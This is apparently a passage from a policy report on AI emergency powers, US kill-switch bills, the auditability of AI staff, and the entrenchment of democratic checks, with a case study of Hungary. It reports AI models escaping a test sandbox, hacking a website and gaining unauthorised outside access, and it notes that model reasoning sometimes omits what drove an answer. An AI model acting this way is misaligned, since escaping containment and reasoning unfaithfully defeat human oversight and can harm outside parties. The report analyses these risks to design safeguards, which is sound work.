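The last column treats the two routes as independent. At s = 0.5, both fail with probability 0.87 × 0.74, or 64 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent. The risk is lowest near that point and then rises, even though open abuse keeps getting harder. All these figures assume that an autocrat has taken office. If the probability of that, δ, is 10 percent, the overall risk is 3.6 percent at s = 0.5 and 4.4 percent at s = 1. If stronger safeguards halve η, the 44 percent in the bottom row falls to 28 percent.

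The reversal depends on the assumptions that officials inside the government learn from the review faster than outsiders do, and that standardisation leaves most of the grey area in place. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might shrink the grey area fast enough to remove the reversal. The simplest version of the model also treats the two routes to abuse as separate, which may understate the danger, because an autocrat who weakens the courts by lawful means can then break the law more safely. Nobody has measured η or δ for a real country, so a government cannot use the model to tell when it has standardised too much.

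In a version of Peterson's model that separates the two parts of standardisation, better records for auditors always reduce the risk, and only the predictable pass mark increases it. Peterson therefore does not recommend keeping fewer records, and instead advises governments to limit who can test drafts against the review, keep reviewers apart from the people who carry out decisions, and reverse abuses quickly. Random audits and changing panels of reviewers would also help, because officials could not rehearse for them. This advice does not threaten the right to reasons, since a citizen learns about one decision while a minister's office could test thousands of drafts. Timing also matters, because Peterson expects a government that automates in a crisis to undo only part of the change afterwards.

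Peterson's model is plausible but untested, and Peterson also describes what evidence would support it. After a change of government, disputed actions that pass every formal check should be more common in agencies with more automation and more standardised reviews. The difference should be largest where officials get quick feedback from the review, and small where AI only advises. Internal logs should show officials rewording the same proposal until it passes. The case for the model would be much weaker if heavily automated agencies did no worse than others after hostile successors took over.

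### Are AI staff easier to audit?

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records that other AI systems can search. This argument has considerable merit, since auditors could also rerun an AI system's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a clerk's decision.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints in test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Auditors should therefore rely more on rerunning cases than on reading explanations. If they use AI to search the logs, it should come from a different developer than the system they are checking.

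People also volunteer information that no auditor has requested. Palmen wrote her memo because she thought the tax authority had done wrong, and an employee chose to report the Ukraine call. An AI agent could send only the alerts that somebody had built in and the current government had left switched on. AI staff are therefore easier to audit than human staff for anyone who can open the log and run the model, but harder for everyone else. An agency that automates an office should keep several people there with full access to the system, protection from dismissal and the right to report what they see directly to parliament.

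## Writing powers for an AI emergency

An AI accident or attack could unfold faster than a legislature can act. If a system escaped its developer's control and copied itself between data centres, officials might need to disconnect servers within hours. To prevent another escape, they might also want to license powerful chips, monitor what data centres run and restrict what researchers publish. The disconnection can end when the last copy is gone, but the other measures would give the government control over computing, communications and research for as long as people feared another escape.

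Small versions of such an accident have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its most powerful models in a sandbox, a computing environment they were not supposed to be able to leave. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says that they moved around the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, through an internet connection that a contractor should not have provided.

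### Acting too early, or too late

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that growing fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. American presidents have already moved toward this on other subjects. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) contrasts the 2019 border-wall emergency with five earlier declarations outside the sanctions law, which all followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Trump said of the wall, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

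AI would be a convenient justification for a leader who wanted to repeat this. Experts will keep issuing warnings, some of them justified, so there will always be a reason to declare an emergency. If no disaster follows, the government can credit its emergency powers, as supporters of Britain's terrorism law did whenever violence fell.

The opposite worry is that governments are unprepared. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, and that Congress has left AI to state laws and general statutes. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers designed for other things and giving the company no due process. It takes no position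 on whether the controls were wise, but wants legislation as soon as possible.

A narrow AI power could meet the concerns behind both positions, but only if it replaced the broad powers. Officials who lack a suitable power will stretch an unsuitable one, which is how emergency powers spread into ordinary government. However, Congress more often adds a new power and leaves the old ones in place.

The legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos go further and defend some uses of emergency powers for good ends. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, read this as a licence for presidents to break the law for causes they like. Chachko and Linos reply on the blog Notice & Comment that they propose a test for courts in stable democracies, where judges actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them. American emergency law fits those conditions poorly,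 since a declaration can last for decades.

### What a US president could already use

Four laws matter most for AI, and two of them need no declaration of emergency.

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency. The act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could use these powers to claim a large share of a cloud company's chips. It can also demand information under the act, and Biden used that power in his 2023 order on AI to make developers report their safety tests.

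Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it. Because the act is designed to get companies to produce things, it is a weak basis for ordering one to switch off an AI model. No court has decided whether the act can force a company to supply a product without its usual restrictions, a separate question raised by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic.

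Export controls are the quickest to use. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. This helps explain why Anthropic had so little procedural protection in June.

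Before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The act therefore fits a foreign hacking campaign much better than an accident in a San Francisco laboratory. Once the emergency is declared, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the act when it proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful models.

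The act also protects personal communications and the exchange of information. Federal judges used those exceptions in 2020 to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and an AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. Since the tariff ruling, presidents also have less room to infer powers from the act's general wording.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the most dangerous of these powers for civil liberties. Once the president proclaims a national emergency, it allows the government to close or take over radio stations and other transmitters. For wire communications, which may include the internet, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war, and a large cyberattack from abroad might be enough. The wire power ends six months after the war or threat does. The section also lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but that clause is almost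 certainly invalid under *Chadha*. The government must compensate owners but not people who lose their connection. Cutting off a region to stop one AI system would also silence the region's newspapers and disrupt its hospitals, so Congress should limit the section to named facilities and require a judge's approval within days.

### The bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

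The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Ted Lieu, would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) describe its main terms.

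| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Time limits, review and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | Shut down or restrict a model, or cut off particular users | No end date; appeals court review; report to Congress with no deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company | Developers report incidents within 72 hours |
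| SAFE AI Act, draft | "Serious and immediate danger" | Commerce secretary | Halt a model | Sponsors promise due process; halting power starts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Any release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Refuse approval | Independent organisations check models |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk on the same scale as in FRONTIER | A judge, at Commerce's request | Block a release | Court rules before the block starts |

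Neely expects the meaning of "imminent" to decide how well Anthropic's bill would work. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House in July, shows why. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the scale in the table, and an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a risk can be present for years without the harm being close, so under this wording a model that might someday help someone build a weapon would already pose an imminent risk. The definition should refer to when the harm is likely to happen.

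*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July text, explains that the Commerce secretary's emergency orders could reach models that a company uses only internally. That is sensible, since OpenAI's models escaped during a test. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that three of the four kinds of critical incident require no harm. A broad trigger is fine for reporting, because a needless report does little harm, but a shutdown order needs a much narrower one.

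The SAFE draft would let the secretary halt models during the 18 months before the safety rules are due. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls this power "targeted emergency authority". Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is too long to wait for the rules. The delay is also bad for civil liberties, because until then a court would lack most of the standards that would help it judge whether an order to halt a model was justified. Congress could let the halting power lapse if the standards are late.

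Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against abuse, since a judge must agree before an official can act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. A duty judge could have ruled within the four days that OpenAI's models were loose. But a faster attack might do its damage before the hearing, so it is safer to let an official act first and put the case before a judge within days.

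Several of these proposals also contain lasting controls. The SAFE draft would let a Commerce agency limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and MONITOR would require approval for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) also backs independent monitors inside AI companies.

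The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. People will disagree about whether such controls are wise, but they belong in a statute, which members of Congress debate in public and courts can review. A statute also lets Congress adopt a permanent policy without presenting it as a temporary response.

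The three Commerce bills leave stronger state laws in place. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security. That is a good point about emergency orders, since a governor who shut down a national service would affect people in other states, who have no vote in that governor's election. States can still set ordinary safety rules.

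### China's emergency plan

China's leaders revised their national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI safety among the risks it covers. The plan sorts most incidents into four grades, and higher levels of government take charge as an incident becomes more serious. Under the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, officials can requisition property but must compensate the owner. Their measures must be proportionate, and if several measures would work, officials should choose the one that best protects people's rights.

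American drafters could usefully copy the graded levels and the duty to choose the mildest measure. But China has no opposition in its legislature and no courts independent of the Communist Party, so officials mostly judge for themselves whether their measures are proportionate. An earlier version of the same law was in force when officials in Zhengzhou turned protesters' health codes red.

### When the government runs the project

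A government might decide it is safest to run the most advanced AI itself, by building its own system or merging private ones. This is a reasonable position, because a single project could end the race between companies and protect its models better than several could. But it would also give a few officials the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

The 2026 bills would do little to restrain such a project. The July text of FRONTIER leaves risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act applies only to organisations that offer their AI to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, unless officials change these criteria.

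The United States is not known to have a project of this kind, but it has new offices that could run one. These include the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, the NSA's AI centre and the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. External audits are a good idea, but a president who can set up a task force by announcement can also give it a different job without a vote in Congress.

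The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent. Few members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. A year after the bombs fell, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved nuclear work to a civilian commission and gave a joint committee of Congress the right to full and current information. An AI project needs such rules from the start, because its managers could use the finished system to resist anyone who tried to impose them later.

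No single official should be able to start training a more capable model, change its standing instructions or send it to another agency. The president should not choose everyone who approves these steps. In the United States, Congress cannot give its own officers a share in executive decisions, but it can fund the project one stage at a time and require a judge's approval before anyone uses the system against people in the country. The opposition should have seats on the committee that receives the project's records.

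Auditors from the GAO and at least two outside organisations should be able to test every version of the model, including for hidden loyalties. A model with a hidden loyalty may behave well in conversation, so auditors need the training data and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training.

The project also needs an end date. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, because its drafters feared a standing army under the executive's control. The same limit would suit an AI project. The statute should also specify what happens to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can keep using the model after the project ends. Officials could destroy all but one copy and lock that one in storage that opens only with keys from several institutions.

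### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most far-reaching argument for permanent control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way for anyone to make a nuclear weapon from a few common materials.

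If a discovery made mass destruction easy, some people among billions would use it, and the threat of punishment would not stop someone willing to die. A society could try to prevent the discovery or change what people want, but neither would be reliable. It might survive only by catching nearly everyone who tried. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and an officer intervenes when it detects a forbidden act. He estimates the cost at under 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend building the system now and accepts that a tyrant could abuse it, but he thinks that in some possible worlds the alternative would be worse.

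AI could be such a technology if a model able to design a pandemic pathogen ran on a home computer. A government can order a company to shut down a model on its own servers, but that order wouldn't affect copies that thousands of people had already downloaded. To stop people from using those copies, the government would have to monitor individuals rather than companies.

Bryan Caplan had argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a worldwide totalitarian government that could not be overthrown would itself be a global catastrophe, and that the wish to prevent other catastrophes might help create it. Bostrom's system is open to this objection because it would stop everyone except the people who controlled it.

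The system would also produce false alarms, as any search for rare attackers does. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more attackers, and in Bostrom's scenario a single attacker may be able to cause a catastrophe.

A more practical reply is to control materials. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an engineered virus usually needs made-to-order DNA, and training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. A few companies and governments handle each of these, so inspectors can monitor them instead of the whole population. This would fail if a deadly technology needed nothing scarce, which is the case Bostrom describes.

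Bostrom's conclusion may well follow if such a technology appears, but nobody has shown that a black ball exists, and governments have often misused much weaker surveillance. He could reply that the tags would take years to build, so waiting for proof might be fatal. That reasoning would justify total surveillance whenever a forecast was frightening enough, which is an extreme form of what Frazier warns about. For now the argument supports strict controls on dangerous materials and on the release of the most dangerous models.

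### Redrafting the kill switch

The emergency clause of the Kill Switch Act lets the homeland security secretary act after a "covered incident". This includes a model pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. Yet the incident must already have occurred, so the secretary could not act on strong evidence that a disaster was hours away. OpenAI could also argue that the July escape was not a covered incident because it began in a test.

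The secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Listed examples include suspending a user whom the secretary considers likely to break the company's terms of service. After an unrelated incident, a secretary could try to suspend a newspaper or a campaign group. A court might find that disproportionate, but only the company can ask for review under the bill, and the company may prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

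The order has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $20 million a day. The secretary must report to Congress but could take months to do so. A separate bill on AI incidents would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours.

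A bounded version could read:

1. The Secretary may issue an order only on written evidence that an accident or crime involving an AI system has caused, or will probably cause within 14 days, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in physical damage or damage to computer systems, or that the system is running on computers without their owners' permission. An escape from a test counts.
2. The order may require a company only to stop or limit the named system, disconnect it from the internet, and preserve its weights and logs. It may not target users for their speech or politics, or give the government the weights or users' messages. Hospitals and other essential services must have time to switch to a backup unless the delay would cost lives.
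3. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a federal judge finds the evidence sufficient and milder measures inadequate. The judge may extend it by up to 14 days at a time, for 60 days in all. The Secretary may not issue a new order on the same evidence. Any longer ban requires a full court hearing.
4. The company, and anyone who loses access, may challenge the order. The court must rule within five days.
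5. The Secretary must send the order and the evidence to the leaders of both parties in each house within 24 hours, and publish a summary within seven days.
6. No other emergency law authorises the government to shut down a commercial AI system. This section expires after two years unless Congress votes to renew it.

Under this version, a judge renews each order and Congress renews only the power itself. If Congress voted on individual orders, it would be deciding cases against named companies, and the Constitution forbids legislatures to punish anyone without a trial. The damage threshold excludes financial losses such as a fall in share prices, because a popular new product could cause them without endangering the public. The 72-hour limit could still allow a dangerous system to be released if the government's evidence were poor or the judge made a mistake. The Secretary could return with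 new evidence, but some harm might happen first.

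## Testing the safeguards against a leader who holds a majority

The redrafted kill-switch clause relies on a judge who will examine the evidence and a Congress that might let the power lapse. Most safeguards similarly depend on how the people in office behave. A leader with a loyal majority can replace those people, often without breaking any law.

A government can change how the country appoints judges, and it can add seats to the top court or lower the judges' retirement age and then fill the vacancies. It can appoint loyalists to long terms at the bodies that regulate the press and run elections. It can redraw districts and change how votes turn into seats. Each step has a respectable precedent somewhere, since many countries set retirement ages for judges and any country with electoral districts has to draw them. A court that reviews the changes one at a time may find each one lawful,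 and the government will have chosen the judges who review the later ones.

### Hungary under Orbán

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won Hungary's April 2010 election with 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. BTI (2026), a survey of democracy around the world, attributes the victory largely to dissatisfaction with the previous government. The alliance had enough seats to amend the constitution, which required two-thirds of the single-chamber parliament. One clause required four-fifths to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but parliament deleted that clause by a two-thirds vote in July 2010.

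In Hungary, the governing Fidesz party gave itself the power to nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's support and raised their number from 11 to 15. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws. A new constitution took effect in January 2012, and in 2013 parliament barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, so Fidesz could protect a law by writing it into the constitution.

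The government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticised the changes, and parliament ended his term early. He won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2016 but did not get his job back.

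A new election law cut Hungary's parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts, abolished run-offs and gave winning parties extra votes. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and 133 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Loyalists came to control 80 percent of media outlets, according to Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026).

Finally, on 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government suspend statutes by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. The government ended that emergency in June and declared another in November. In May 2022 Fidesz amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country, such as Ukraine, would also justify an emergency. Some decrees had little to do with the virus or the war, including one that restricted teachers' right to strike. Orbán's two-thirds majority could already have passed almost any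 statute, so the decrees mainly let him avoid parliamentary debate.

### What his successor could undo

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. Orbán had built the electoral system to reward the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza.

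Magyar's first bill ended the emergency. Scheppele reports that the bill ran to sixty pages, because cancelling every decree at once would have left people unsure what the law was. The officials whom Orbán had appointed for up to twelve years were harder to deal with. Three of them sat on a council that had to approve the budget, with terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. If two of them refused and parliament missed the 31 March deadline, the president, another Orbán ally, could dissolve parliament and call an election.

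Scheppele expected the president and the Constitutional Court to block most reforms. Parliament removed that obstacle on 13 July with the constitution's 17th Amendment. Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) gives the vote as 139 to 6, with Fidesz and its ally absent. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), from a Polish research centre, describes the main changes:

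| Check | Under Fidesz | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | 12-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms, an age limit of 70, and four of the 15 judges out |
| Review of budget and tax laws | Restricted | Restored |
| Budget council | Could veto the budget | No veto |
| Laws needing two-thirds to change | Included fiscal policy and state assets | These areas returned to simple majorities |
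| Public broadcaster | Loyal to Fidesz | New managers and editorial rules |
| Election law | Large bonus for the winner | Reform planned |

The last row may be the hardest to change, because the party that could repeal the bonus now benefits from it.

Tisza could do all this because it had two-thirds of the seats. Poland's government, which took office in 2023 without such a majority, has achieved much less against a hostile president and constitutional court. Orbán's defences were therefore weak against Tisza, but would have been strong against a party that had beaten him narrowly.

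The removal of President Tamás Sulyok has drawn the most criticism. Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), objected that the public had only five days to comment, and compared the new age limit for constitutional judges to the one Fidesz had used. McCarthy (2026), in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, denies that voters authorised Magyar to weaken constitutional barriers. Ancsy (2026), in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*, reports Fidesz's complaint that a new office for recovering public assets has wide powers and that people have limited means of challenging it. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body, planned to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*.

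Magyar had a reason to avoid impeachment, since the Constitutional Court, whose president was Orbán's former chief prosecutor, would have conducted it. That does not excuse the five-day consultation. A future majority can now cite the amendment when it wants to remove a president it dislikes. Scheppele also cites research on the last thirty years which found that 90 percent of democracies that had recovered from such a period relapsed within five years.

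### Does law restrain leaders at all?

A constitution's failure to restrain Orbán is consistent with the argument Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make about American presidents. *The Executive Unbound* argues that legislatures and courts know too little and act too late to limit a modern executive, even in ordinary times. As evidence, it reports that court orders accounted for less than 4 percent of releases from Guantánamo. In a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy (*Eric Posner, Guest-Blogging About Executive Unbound*), Posner adds that political elites accepted the shift of power to the executive because they thought only a powerful executive could handle modern economic and security problems.

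On their account, presidents hold back because they will lose elections if they lose voters' trust. Voters cannot see what a president knows, so an honest president has to show good faith by doing things that a would-be autocrat would be unwilling to do, such as appointing opponents or publishing information. A reviewer for the Mises Institute objects that these signals show only that a leader is sincere, and that a leader who sincerely believes the country needs saving could send them and still do great harm.

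In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq (2012) replies that presidents often behave as if law binds them. During the financial crisis of September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation. Congress later stopped Barack Obama from emptying Guantánamo by attaching conditions to spending bills. Huq concludes that law and politics work together to constrain presidents, and that neither is sufficient alone.

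Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that citizens can stop a leader who violates their rights if enough of them resist together, but each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a leader takes something worth 3 from one of two groups. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both resist. The victims should resist if they see more than a one-in-three chance that the other group will join them. The other group has lost nothing yet. If it sees a 50 percent chance of being the next victim, it expects to lose 1.5, so it should resist only if it sees more than a two-in-three chance that the victims will too. The leader can keep this second group from resisting by promising not to target it.

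A clear rule makes both groups more confident, because each knows the other has seen the same violation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that a legal system can coordinate people this way only if its rules are public, clear, stable and general. Officials face a similar problem. Dragu and Polborn (2021) show that a ruler may choose a lawful policy over a preferred unlawful one because officials would put less effort into carrying out the unlawful one. How much effort they withhold depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. Obedient AI agents would put equal effort into both policies, which would remove the ruler's reason to choose the lawful one.

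Hungary supports part of each theory. Voters removed Orbán after courts had failed to, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. But that took sixteen years, and for much of that time the law determined how much public opinion counted. Fidesz kept the power to rewrite the constitution in 2014 with 45 percent of the vote. Public opinion also depends on what people can read and watch, which Fidesz shaped through media law and state advertising.

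Weingast's argument helps explain why resistance was so weak for so long. Fidesz usually changed a rule before doing what the old rule forbade, so there was seldom an obvious violation for people to unite against. The ban on Budapest Pride, by contrast, was easy to understand, and the marchers openly defied it. An election result is clearer still, and Orbán conceded quickly. Scheppele describes how officials then leaked scans of documents they had been ordered to shred. An AI agent given the same order would have kept no private copies. The officials had presumably made theirs earlier, but coming forward was safer once everyone knew the government had lost.

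EU law, which Orbán could not amend alone, also helped. The EU withheld billions of euros over corruption and the loss of judicial independence. Huq's view therefore fits Hungary best. Drafters should put the most effort into rules that keep elections fair and make violations easy to see, because public opinion depends on both.

### What entrenchment costs

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law.

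| Method | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A minority can block good reforms | The election system gives one party a supermajority |
| Unamendable clause | Judges have the last word, even when they are wrong | A loyal court reinterprets the clause |
| Staggered appointments | Old appointees can obstruct a new government | One party stays in power long enough to appoint everyone |
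| Federal division | Local abuses and uneven responses to a crisis | The centre takes over the states or their money |
| Independent funding | Parliament cannot easily cut a bad agency | A loyal head declines to spend the money |
| International court | Distant judges overrule elected ones, slowly | The government ignores the ruling or pays damages |

An unamendable clause can work even in bad conditions. In November 1975, during India's Emergency, the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that barred courts from reviewing Indira Gandhi's election, because it damaged the constitution's basic structure. But she kept her seat because parliament had also changed the election law retroactively. Honduras had an unamendable ban on re-electing presidents, but its Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

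When appointments are staggered, shorter terms let a government choose a majority of the court sooner. If 15 judges serve 12-year terms and retire at even intervals, a government appoints 1.25 a year and has chosen a majority of eight after 6.4 years. With nine-year terms, it needs only 4.8 years. Hungary's shorter terms will remove Orbán's judges sooner, but will also let Magyar or a successor fill the court more quickly. Cross-party nomination would reduce that danger, but seats might stay empty when the parties cannot agree.

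Federal division of power and independent funding fail more directly. In July 1932 Germany's chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, the largest state. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank so that Congress cannot withhold it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the central bank that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

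Technology strengthens the usual objection to entrenchment. A constitution that regulated "telephone tapping" in 1990 would not cover a model that infers people's politics from their purchases. A two-thirds rule for changing AI law could leave a dangerous loophole open for years, or keep a ban on a tool that had since become safe and useful. Constitutional text also tends to last. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* found that only 17 countries had ever dropped their emergency provisions, and most of those soon adopted new ones.

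The best response is to entrench the rules about who decides in the constitution and leave technical rules, such as accuracy standards and lists of permitted tools, in ordinary statutes that are easy to amend. The constitution could require a human judge for detention, cross-party control of the auditor who reads government AI logs, and a supermajority to change election law. None of these requirements depends on how a model works.

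### A stress test

In this hypothetical case, a leader's party holds 110 of 200 seats (55 percent). The top court is friendly to the leader, and only the leader's office has the best AI. The leader declares an emergency after a cyberattack. The constitution forbids dissolving parliament. An emergency lapses after 30 days unless 101 members vote to renew it, and after three months renewal takes 120 votes. Amending the constitution takes 134 votes, but a simple majority can change any statute, including the election law.

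| | Probably still works | Probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Parliament can meet; officers and local judges can refuse; outside offices receive the AI logs | A vote to end the emergency; an appeal to the top court |
| First month | The opposition's right to see files; lawsuits that make abuses public; regional governments | The first renewal vote |
| First year | The 120-vote renewal; the constitution's two-thirds rule; foreign courts and lenders | Statutory limits on AI, auditors and election rules |

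To end the emergency on the first day, the opposition's 90 members need 11 votes from the leader's party, or 10 percent of it. In South Korea, about 17 percent of the president's party voted against martial law, but those members were reacting to soldiers at the legislature, and this leader has sent none. A rule against dissolving the legislature would help, but *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* found one in only 15 percent of emergency provisions in 2017. Human officers may still refuse to make an unlawful arrest. If AI agents do the officers' work, the outcome depends on who can change the agents' instructions that night.

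During the first month, exclusive access to AI starts to give the leader an advantage. The leader's staff can use every neglected legal power at once and test draft orders against automated reviews until they pass, as in Peterson's model. They can also work out which members might defect and what would keep each of them loyal. Opposition members can demand the files but have weaker tools for reading them. Renewal passes if at most nine of the leader's members withhold their votes.

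After three months, the leader needs ten opposition votes to continue the emergency. If the opposition refuses, the emergency ends, but 101 members can enact the same powers permanently. The leader's majority can also abolish the auditor or rewrite its mandate, although Forethought lists government oversight among the protections that a leader cannot remove unilaterally. Forethought's proposal to share advanced AI with several independent groups would help more if those groups had the systems before the crisis, under contracts the executive could not cancel.

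The election law is the weakest point. The leader cannot amend the constitution with 110 seats, but could pass an election law like Hungary's and win 134 seats at the next election with less than half the vote. By then the courts would be unlikely to object. If changing the election law required a two-thirds vote, the leader would have to face voters under the old rules. This requirement matters more than any of the deadlines, although it would also preserve an election law that was already unfair.

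An observer should watch for these signs, most of which would appear before the emergency:

- the government changes the size, retirement age or appointment rules of the top court
- a bill changes the election law within a year of a vote
- emergency decrees deal with matters unrelated to the emergency, such as strikes
- ministers copy emergency powers into an ordinary bill
- an agency replaces staff who could refuse orders with AI agents whose instructions no outsider may read
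- the auditor loses access to logs, or its head leaves early

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, and Magyar's government changed the retirement age for constitutional judges within months of taking office. A useful test is whether a government would accept the new rule if it lost the next election. The eight-year limit on prime ministers does fairly well on this test because it also binds Magyar. The 12-year limit on members of parliament does worse because it counts past service, so it will bar many Fidesz members from the next election but hardly anyone from a party as new as Tisza.
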